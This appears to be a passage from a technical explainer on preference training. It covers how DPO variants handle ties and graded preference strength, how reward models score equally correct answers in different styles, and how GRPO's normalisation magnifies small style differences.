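The added term always has the opposite sign to g, so random choices shrink the reward gaps due to correctness as well as style, without changing which response ranks higher. With θ = 3, a true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.38, a true gap of 2 becomes 1.61, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51.

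### Adding tied pairs to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested the two tie models on translation and summarisation. They had no ties from human annotators, so they built their own. For translation, the 7-billion-parameter language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations became a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. Half of the pairs in the combined training set were therefore ties.

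For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used an existing set of human comparisons. They trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on the whole set with DPO. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

They trained ordinary DPO once on the clear pairs alone and once on all pairs, where counting the nominal winner of each tie as a real one made the tie a forced choice. They trained the two tie-aware versions on all pairs with the ties marked. The reward model PairRM judged the summaries against 256 written by people.

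| Training | Best BLEURT score, Chinese to English | Best win rate, summaries | Win rate at β = 0.3, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 71.5% | 63.7% |
| DPO, tied pairs added as wins | 66.6 | 69.5% | 58.6% |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper, ties marked | 67.1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| DPO with Davidson, ties marked | 67.1 | 71.5% | 68.8% |

The BLEURT column omits one run whose translations were three times as long as the references. Before preference training, the translation model scored 61.6.

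Ordinary DPO lost some performance when it had to treat ties as wins, and the tie-aware versions generally avoided that loss. They also stayed closer to the reference model, which Chen and colleagues measured with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. DPO on clear pairs needed a divergence of at least 29 to reach a BLEURT score of 67.1, while the Rao–Kupper version needed 12 and the Davidson version needed 13.

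The differences in quality are small, though. For translation from French, the best scores of all four methods lie between 76.4 and 76.6. For summaries, the Rao–Kupper version has a lower best win rate than ordinary DPO with ties, but reaches it at a much smaller divergence (12 against 71). With only 256 summaries, a difference of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

The nominal winners in the constructed ties appear to have meant little. When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair of summaries, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 60.9%, slightly above the 58.6% it had with the original labels.

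The clearest result concerns the gaps that the models assign to new pairs. The researchers built 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs from translations that they had not used in training. At β = 0.1, the means and standard deviations of the reward gaps were:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs added as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
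| DPO with Rao–Kupper, ties marked | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO with Davidson, ties marked | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When the model is trained on clear pairs alone, its average gap for tied pairs is close to zero only because large positive and negative gaps cancel. For most ties, the model assigns a probability close to 0 or 1 that one translation is better, although the two have almost the same BLEURT score. Discarding ties from the training data therefore does not prevent strong preferences between translations with similar BLEURT scores. Something other than measured quality must cause these preferences. Style is one candidate, but Chen and colleagues did not examine which features were responsible.

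In the run missing from the table above, which used DPO on clear pairs at β = 0.1, the model learned to write long, repetitive translations that BLEURT did not penalise. With ties added, translations at the same β were only 16% longer than the references under ordinary DPO and 22% longer under the Rao–Kupper version. This suggests that ties can limit drift in style, but they don't always. In translation from French, the Rao–Kupper version at β = 0.1 wrote translations 60% longer than the references, compared with 40% for DPO on clear pairs.

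### Ties from AI judges and from people

*TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) tests the same idea on general conversation. It uses Rao and Kupper's formulas with a lower threshold, α = 0.5, at which equal responses tie about 24% of the time. Guo and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, in which 0% to 30% of pairs were ties, and counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same overall score. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on each set and tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 Turbo marks out of 10.

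| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. But its largest lead, 0.28 points for Mistral, came when the data had no ties, so that lead must come from the threshold's effect on clear preferences. With Mistral, more ties meant lower scores under both methods. The datasets were all the same size, so each added tie replaced a clear preference.

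Guo and colleagues also trained on ties from people, using a set of Arena votes of which 17% were ties. Adding the ties lowered DPO's accuracy in predicting clear preferences from 77.5% to 76.3%. TODO's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 78.5% with a threshold of α = 0.1 and from 77.5% to 77.9% at α = 0.5, but fell from 77.3% to 76.4% at α = 0.8. On a test set of 1,500 pairs, the size of their UltraFeedback test, chance alone moves such figures by about one percentage point. The human ties therefore seem harmless to a tie-aware loss with a low threshold, and any benefit is small.

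Liu, Ge and Zhu used AI models to find ties. They asked Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B whether the two responses in each pair of HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic, were equally good. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen marked 3,553, which is still only about 2% of the data. To give ties more effect on training, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on smaller sets with a higher share of them. The more ties a set contained, the more often the tie-aware model's responses beat those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. One AI model labelled the ties and the other judged the responses.

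None of these experiments measured a preference for style directly. They tested overall quality, accuracy or the size of reward gaps, and mostly used ties that an automatic score or an AI model had assigned.

### Style choices that never become ties

Every method for handling ties applies only to pairs labeled as ties. When an annotator sees that two solutions are both correct and picks the one with headings, the dataset records a win. Discarding ties doesn't remove that win, splitting the label evenly between tied responses doesn't change it, and a model that includes ties as a possible outcome still counts it as evidence that the response with headings is better.

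In the Arena votes on mathematics that Jung and colleagues checked, voters picked a winner in 56% of the pairs where both answers were equally correct, so the way training treats ties could affect at most the other 44%. That share may be far smaller with AI judges, since GPT-4.1 declared ties only about a fifth as often as human voters did on Search Arena.

A tie model can even slightly increase the weight of style relative to correctness if annotators never use the tie option. Suppose the more styled response wins 80% of equally correct pairs, the correct response wins 95% of one-correct pairs with matching styles, and there are no ties. The ordinary loss gives weights of 1.39 for style and 2.94 for correctness, so a wrong answer scores as high as a correct one if it leads by 2.1 units of style. The Rao–Kupper loss with its threshold fixed at log 3 gives weights of 2.24 and 4.00, which reduces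 the required lead to 1.8 units. Its formulas assign some probability to ties that never occur, so both weights grow to compensate, and the style weight grows proportionally more. A threshold estimated from the data would shrink to zero and avoid this.

Tie labels can also come from a correctness test instead of an annotator's verdict. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* applies the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to right-or-wrong results, where two models tie on a question if both solve it or both fail. The same rule would turn the win for the pencil solution with headings into a tie if applied to training data. It would also erase any real advantage in clarity or sound reasoning that the annotator had noticed. Constructed ties therefore work best when the two responses differ only in features the developer wants the reward to ignore.

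## Margins and the recorded strength of a preference

The standard loss gives full weight to a win for the pencil solution with headings, even if the annotator barely cared about the headings. Many annotation scales also record how much better the preferred response is, and a developer can build that grade into the loss. If annotators grade preferences for style as slight and those for correctness as strong, the grades could limit how much the model learns about style.

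### Two ways to use a grade

The first way, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts a margin m from the reward gap g between the chosen and the rejected response:

margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

The second multiplies the whole loss by a pair weight w:

weighted loss = −w · log σ(g)

Stronger grades get a larger m or w. The derivatives are

d(margin loss)/dg = −(1 − σ(g − m))

d(weighted loss)/dg = −w · (1 − σ(g))

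The size of the derivative is the force with which a pair pushes its reward gap up. *HelpSteer2-Preference* sets both m and w to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With those values, the forces are:

| Reward gap | Margin, slight | Margin, strong | Weight, slight (same as plain loss) | Weight, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
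| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Under the weighted loss, a strong preference always produces a gradient three times as large as a slight one does. Under the margin loss, the strength of the preference has little effect on the gradient while the reward model scores the rejected answer far above the preferred one. It has the most effect once the preferred answer scores higher, when a strong preference can produce a gradient up to 7.4 times as large as a slight one does.

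The two losses also converge to different style weights. Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. So if annotators give every equally correct pair the same grade and the more styled response wins 80% of them, the weighted loss gives the same style weight as the plain loss, 1.39. The margin loss gives 2.15 if the grade is always "slightly better" and 4.10 if it is always "much better". With a style weight of 4.10, the predicted win rate for the more styled response is 98% rather than the actual 80%, so training with margins leads to predictions of more agreement than annotators showed.

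Neither loss penalizes a reward gap for being too large, although "slightly better" could reasonably mean that the gap should be small. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that does penalize large gaps. Each grade covers an interval of reward gaps, and training learns the thresholds between intervals along with the reward. If "slightly better" covers gaps from t₁ to t₂, the upward force on a gap g is σ(t₂ − g) − σ(g − t₁), which is zero at the interval's midpoint and negative above that point. With thresholds of 1 and 2, the loss for a "slightly better" pair pushes a gap of 3 down with a force of 0.61.

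### Llama 2's margins

Meta's annotators chose one of two responses and graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* compares two sets of margins with the plain loss. The smaller margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often each reward model gave the chosen response the higher score on held-out pairs from Meta's helpfulness data:

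| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Margins raised average accuracy by about half a percentage point, with the largest gain on the clearest preferences. The larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties. They also split the scores into a high and a low group, and according to the report, reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

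Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators, so correctly predicting a preference for style also raises a reward model's accuracy. In Meta's human evaluations comparing Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, people sometimes preferred Llama 2's response for its style when both answers were correct.

Meta's safety data offer a rough parallel to pairs of correct answers, because annotators also recorded whether each response was safe. Their preferences were much harder to predict when both responses were safe, as they were in 47% of the pairs. A reward model scored the chosen response higher 93% of the time when only that response was safe, but only 56% of the time when both were.

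Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, improvements diminished after scaling. A plausible explanation is that a large dataset already shows how strong a preference is through how often one kind of response beats another, so the grade adds less information. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* kept only pairs with the top two grades, which is equivalent to giving those pairs a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Lambert notes that using preference strength has not become standard practice, and that developers most often keep only which response won.

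### The same data under different losses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* directly compares the plain, margin and weighted losses. For most pairs, at least three annotators chose a winner and rated how strongly they preferred it. The researchers averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. They dropped pairs if even those three ratings were far apart or if the average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B.

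They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Three of its four categories showed clear differences:

| Loss | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The weighted loss had the best overall score, and the margin loss was no better than the plain one. The plain loss did best in the reasoning category, the closest test of correctness, which pairs correct with incorrect solutions in mathematics and programming. The order reversed when the researchers started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, with reasoning scores of 95.4 for the plain loss, 95.8 for the margin loss and 96.7 for the weighted loss. Grades therefore did not consistently help or harm the recognition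 of correct answers. The researchers used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so differences of a point or so may partly reflect that selection.

They say the weighted loss does better because a margin can heavily penalise a correct ranking. The weighted loss concentrates training on serious errors instead. If annotators marked a response "much better" and the reward model puts it ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the model puts it behind by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15.

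Later comparisons do not confirm that weighting is generally better. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The weighted loss had the higher average on RewardBench in five of the six cases, but the margin loss had the higher total on RM-Bench in four of the six.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also found little difference between the three losses when applying them to DPO. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, the length-corrected win rates were 40.4% for the plain version, 41.1% for the margin version and 41.0% for the weighted version, with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

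Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, also found small gains from margins alone. They trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 and had a reward model compare the responses on 800 prompts. Adding margins based on the grades gave a win rate against ordinary DPO of 50.6% at 1 billion parameters and 54.8% at 8 billion.

DPO's implicit score is a sum over tokens, so a response's length affects how easily it meets a margin. Dividing each score by the response's length raised the larger model's win rate to 56.6%. The win rate reached 65.3% when Khorasani and colleagues also learned a separate scale for each prompt, which makes the loss less sensitive on prompts where the reward gap tends to fall short of the margin. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than the margin.

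### How reliable are the grades?

Grades can help only if they carry information, and slight preferences seem to carry little. In the repeat-judgment study from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the overall agreement of 68.0% hides a difference between the grades:

| Original grade | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

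If people always repeated some of their preferences and chose at random in the rest, half of the random choices would agree by chance. The 58.6% agreement rate for slight preferences would then mean that 83% of them were random, compared with 52% of strong preferences.

This calculation overstates the noise, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a disagreement. If random repeats included that answer as often as judgments in the main study did (18%), the estimates would fall to 70% and 44%. The estimates are still rough because there were so few comparisons, and chance alone could produce the 15-point difference between the grades. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" verdict.

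Giving slight preferences small margins or weights therefore makes sense as protection against noise, but it does less against a style preference that annotators share. If most annotators slightly prefer headings, the average will still favor headings even when each individual verdict is unreliable.

Agreement between annotators is another possible measure of strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested it on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Their method does not assign a number to each grade. It ranks pairs by the strength of the preference and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. For two pairs, the stronger with gap g₁ and the weaker with gap g₂, training maximises

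e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The first factor increases with the stronger pair's gap, and the second is the Bradley–Terry probability for the weaker pair. If both gaps are 1, training pushes the stronger pair's gap up with a gradient of magnitude 0.58 and the weaker pair's gap down with one of magnitude 0.15. The method can therefore shrink the weaker pair's gap even though annotators preferred one of its answers.

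Kaufmann and colleagues tried several signals of strength and averaged the results over 30 training runs. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, ranking pairs by agreement between annotators improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the plain loss. This method also matched the plain loss's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own ratings of strength, "slight" or "clear", improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). They also tried response time, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is strong, but it performed poorly.

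The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers compared stated grades only within one annotator's work and could form rankings only from pairs with different grades, which limited the number of rankings. The 2025 paper *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* proposes another way to avoid individual grading scales, which is to ask which of two preferences is stronger, even when they concern different prompts, and use the weaker pair's reward gap as the margin for the stronger pair.

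Agreement among annotators doesn't show whether they prefer a solution for its merit or because they like the same style. If all four annotators prefer the pencil solution with headings, the pair ranks among the strongest preferences in the data, alongside pairs in which all four noticed a wrong answer.

### When annotators grade style as "much better"

The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* allow all three grades for a pair of correct answers. Annotators should choose "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting. In one example, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the longer, better-formatted one is graded "slightly better". Annotators should choose "better" when both answers are correct and follow the instructions but one is clearer or better formatted. As in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, major differences in formatting can justify "much better", the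 same grade given to a correct answer over a wrong one.

A constructed example shows what this does to the two-part reward. The more styled response wins 80% of equally correct pairs, and the correct response wins 95% of one-correct pairs with matching styles. Annotators grade every one-correct pair "much better", and margins and weights are 1, 2 and 3 as before. The table shows how many units of style a wrong answer needs to match a correct one's score:

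| Grade for equally correct pairs | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Better | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Much better | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

When annotators grade style preferences as slight, the margin loss gives style less influence relative to correctness than the plain loss does. Llama 2's larger margins strengthen this effect if annotators grade those preferences "negligibly better", which carries a margin of zero. A wrong answer then needs a style lead of 4.2 units to outscore a correct one. If annotators instead grade the better-looking answer "better" or "much better", the margin loss gives style more relative influence than the plain loss does. This happens because the margin adds a similar amount to the weights on style and correctness, and the style weight is smaller, so it grows by a larger proportion.

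The weighted loss has no effect in this example because each kind of pair has a single grade and determines its own part of the reward. It can help when annotators use style only to break ties, as in the earlier example where the two kinds of pair pull the style weight in different directions. If half of those pairs are equally correct, a wrong answer needs a style lead of 3.0 units to outscore a correct one. Weighting the one-correct pairs three times as heavily raises the required lead to 3.8, the same as if only 25% of the pairs were equally correct. If annotators grade the preferred answer "much better" in both kinds of pair, the weighting doesn't change the mix and therefore doesn't help.

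Weights can also strengthen a style preference when the people who hold it feel more strongly than those who don't. In the table's example, suppose annotators who prefer headings always mark "much better" and those who prefer plain text always mark "slightly better". The 80% majority then counts as 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The style weight rises from 1.39 to 2.48, and a wrong answer needs a lead of only 1.2 units.

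Afsharrad and colleagues found that models trained with grades can still favour style heavily. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. Models trained with margins picked the better response in only 32–41% of these comparisons, and models trained with weights in 33–48%, where guessing would give 50%. When the better response also had the more elaborate style, both groups were right 79–91% of the time. Only two of the 18 models trained with learned thresholds scored above 50% on the hard comparisons. These results don't show whether grades reduced or increased the bias, because the RM-Bench comparison included no model trained with the plain loss.

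A grade records how strong a preference is, but not why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also collected written reasons. A language model classified 61% of them as discussing correctness or completeness, 30% coherence or clarity, and 24% length, with some covering more than one. A developer could use these reasons to reserve large margins for preferences based on correctness. The researchers instead trained models to write a justification before choosing a response, and these models scored lower on RewardBench than the reward models trained on grades.

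## What trained reward models and language models do with equally correct answers

A reward model scores each response separately, so researchers can compare the scores of several correct answers. If only correctness affected the scores, they would be nearly equal. Large differences mean that something else affects them too, and reinforcement learning will push a language model towards whatever the higher-scoring answers have in common.

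### Questions with many right answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with its Ties subset, a set of 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers.

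Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" scores of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5, and gives the wrong answer "brown" 3.0. All the correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the arbitrary preference for "red" over "violet" (1.5) is three times as large as the preference for "violet" over "brown" (0.5). With scores of 4.2, 4.0, 3.9 and 1.0, the correct answers would still rank above the wrong one, and they would differ from each other by less than they differ from it.

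The results from June 2025 cover reward models and general language models acting as judges:

| Model | Type | Ties score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained by Malik and colleagues | Reward model | 88.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 86.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 81.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 71.7 |
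| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 67.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, trained by Malik and colleagues | Reward model | 60.6 |

Judges may have an advantage here because they often give several answers the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10. If a judge gives every right answer a 10, those ratings have no spread.

The choice of training pairs can greatly affect a reward model's score. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another and 87.6 after training on both. Combining the same datasets helped much less with Tülu 3 8B as the base model, where the scores were 56.1 and 57.5 for the single datasets and 60.6 for both. Malik and colleagues report the best of several runs for each combination, so small differences mean little.

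More recently, Nikulkov trained reward models of several sizes on the same set of about 80,000 pairs (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026). The table shows how often models trained with the standard loss agreed with the labels on held-out pairs, along with their Ties scores. The last column gives the Ties scores of models trained with a DPO-style loss.

| Base model | Agreement on held-out pairs | Ties, standard loss | Ties, DPO-style loss |
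|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 20.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 81.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 76.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 69.0 | 17.5 |

The 8B and 14B Qwen models differ by only three percentage points in agreement but by about 60 points on Ties. A developer who checks only held-out agreement could easily miss the gap on Ties. The smaller model also did much worse on factual questions (40.2 against 67.6), so its Ties score may be low because it often ranked wrong answers above right ones, not necessarily because it gave right answers widely different scores.

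The low scores in the last column may have a simpler cause. DPO's implicit score depends on the probability of the exact words, so nothing makes the scores for "red" and "violet" equal.

Two studies of AI judges, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), used RewardBench 2 but left out the Ties subset because it did not suit their evaluation methods. In the rest of the benchmark, the judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

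Red and green are different answers in the same style, so the Ties subset measures arbitrary preferences in general rather than preferences for style. An example from Nikulkov keeps the answer the same and varies the wording. It uses a reward model based on Qwen3 32B that gives a meaningful score after every token, showing where a response gains or loses score. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the model gave the plain answer "Rome" the highest final score. With "It is Rome", the score fell during the opening words and rose sharply at "Rome". With "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", it fell after "Rome" and only partly recovered. All three answers are correct, and the shortest is arguably the best reply to such a simple question. The example covers only one question and one model, but it shows that a style preference can favour brevity as well as length.

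### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Differences between right answers do the most harm when they are large enough to put a wrong answer ahead. RM-Bench tests for this by taking a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts and producing the three versions described earlier: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. It then compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one:

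| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the right response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard comparisons, the wrong one does. The benchmark never compares two right responses, but a large difference between easy and hard accuracy shows that style strongly affects a reward model's scores.

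Liu and colleagues use three answers about Schrödinger's cat to illustrate the problem. The right answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the factual error.

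In 2024, a leading reward model got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, slightly worse than guessing. The best models have since improved enormously, as results collected by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, show:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
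| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same model with 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. The best of them scores only four percentage points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so a reward model that learns from preferences need not let style override correctness. The base model still matters, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama versions had the same training but differ by 16 points on hard comparisons.

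A good Ties score does not guarantee resistance to style. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 86.2 on Ties but got only 54.0% of hard comparisons right. An older model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, did worse on Ties (66.3) and slightly better on hard comparisons (55.8%).

The influence of style is clearest in mathematics. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on an earlier Skywork dataset. In one run, it picked the right solution in 89.9% of easy comparisons, 60.7% of normal ones and 17.8% of hard ones. It could recognise a right solution to some extent when the styles matched, but it usually preferred a wrong solution written in a more elaborate style.

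They then tried to remove the bias without collecting new data. For each training pair, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, then trained it again with those weights. When a weight was negative, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

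Hard accuracy across all subjects rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the improvement partly reflects tuning to the test. The model's score fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which they did not use for tuning.

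### Biases in recent reward models

A model that has learned to resist long, heavily formatted answers can become biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a wordier correct one of about 477 words. They measured how often each correct version outscored the wrong solution. Since the wrong solution stayed the same, any difference between the two rates had to come from a difference between the correct answers.

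All five models showed a difference. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, scored the wordy version higher. Several newer models scored it lower, and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. Real preference data usually lean mildly towards longer responses. According to earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite, the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons in open datasets, and reward models amplify this imbalance.

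The models' accuracy in choosing a correct answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A model can reasonably score a hedged correct answer slightly below a direct one, but not below a confident wrong one. The position of the correct option in a list affected the scores of all five models too.

Some reward models give higher scores to responses written in the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, or 4–16% of the variation in reward rankings. Quality could explain part of this, because responses typical of a stronger model may also be better.

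The researchers removed much of the length bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates wordy correct answers from concise ones, and subtracting it. When reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each math problem, the subtraction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A length bias this small seems to cause few wrong picks, although it can still determine which correct answer the model picks.

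### Training on a group of correct answers

Reinforcement learning can turn small differences in score into strong training signals. In group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a language model writes several responses to one prompt, and a reward model or checking program scores them. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024:

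A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the response's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have a stronger effect.

Suppose all four responses in a group are correct and have style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Each one's reward is 1 for correctness plus a small weight times its style score.

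| Weight on style | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02, 1.04, 1.06, 1.08 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 1.0002, 1.0004, 1.0006, 1.0008 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Reducing the weight on style a hundredfold leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four. The most styled response therefore gets more than three-quarters of the largest possible advantage. The effect disappears only if the weight is zero or so small that ε matters.

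Style affects the advantages much less when one response in the group is wrong. If the fourth response is wrong but keeps its style score of 0.8, its reward is 0.08, and the advantages become 0.53, 0.58, 0.63 and −1.73. Raising a correct response's style score from 0.2 to 0.6 now adds 0.10 to its advantage, compared with 1.79 when all four are correct.

All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. A model that answers a prompt correctly half the time gets all four answers in a group right 6% of the time, compared with 81% at 95% accuracy. The model learns nothing from these groups if the reward only checks correctness, but if the reward also favors a style even slightly, the model learns that style from them at nearly full strength. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the total change.

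The same thing can happen with a learned reward model, because it rarely gives two correct answers the same score. If the scores for three wordings of "Rome" differ by a few hundredths, GRPO magnifies the differences, whether they reflect quality, style or noise.

Some variants of GRPO treat small differences in reward differently. *StructReward* (2026) leaves out any group whose standard deviation is below 0.0001, to avoid creating artificial preferences between responses with effectively equal rewards. This rule would not exclude the group in the example, where the standard deviation is 0.022. It would do so only if the weight on style were below about 0.00045.

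*C-GRPO* (2026) divides by the whole batch's standard deviation rather than each group's. The stated reason is that its groups vary in size, but the change would also let the weight on style affect the advantages again. In a batch containing only the all-correct group and the group with one error, the standard deviation is 0.29, and the advantages in the all-correct group shrink to between −0.10 and 0.10. This reduction depends on errors elsewhere in the batch. If every group is all-correct and has the same spread of style, the advantages return to between −1.34 and 1.34. Subtracting the mean without dividing would keep them between −0.03 and 0.03 in either case.

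### Combining a correctness score with a preference score

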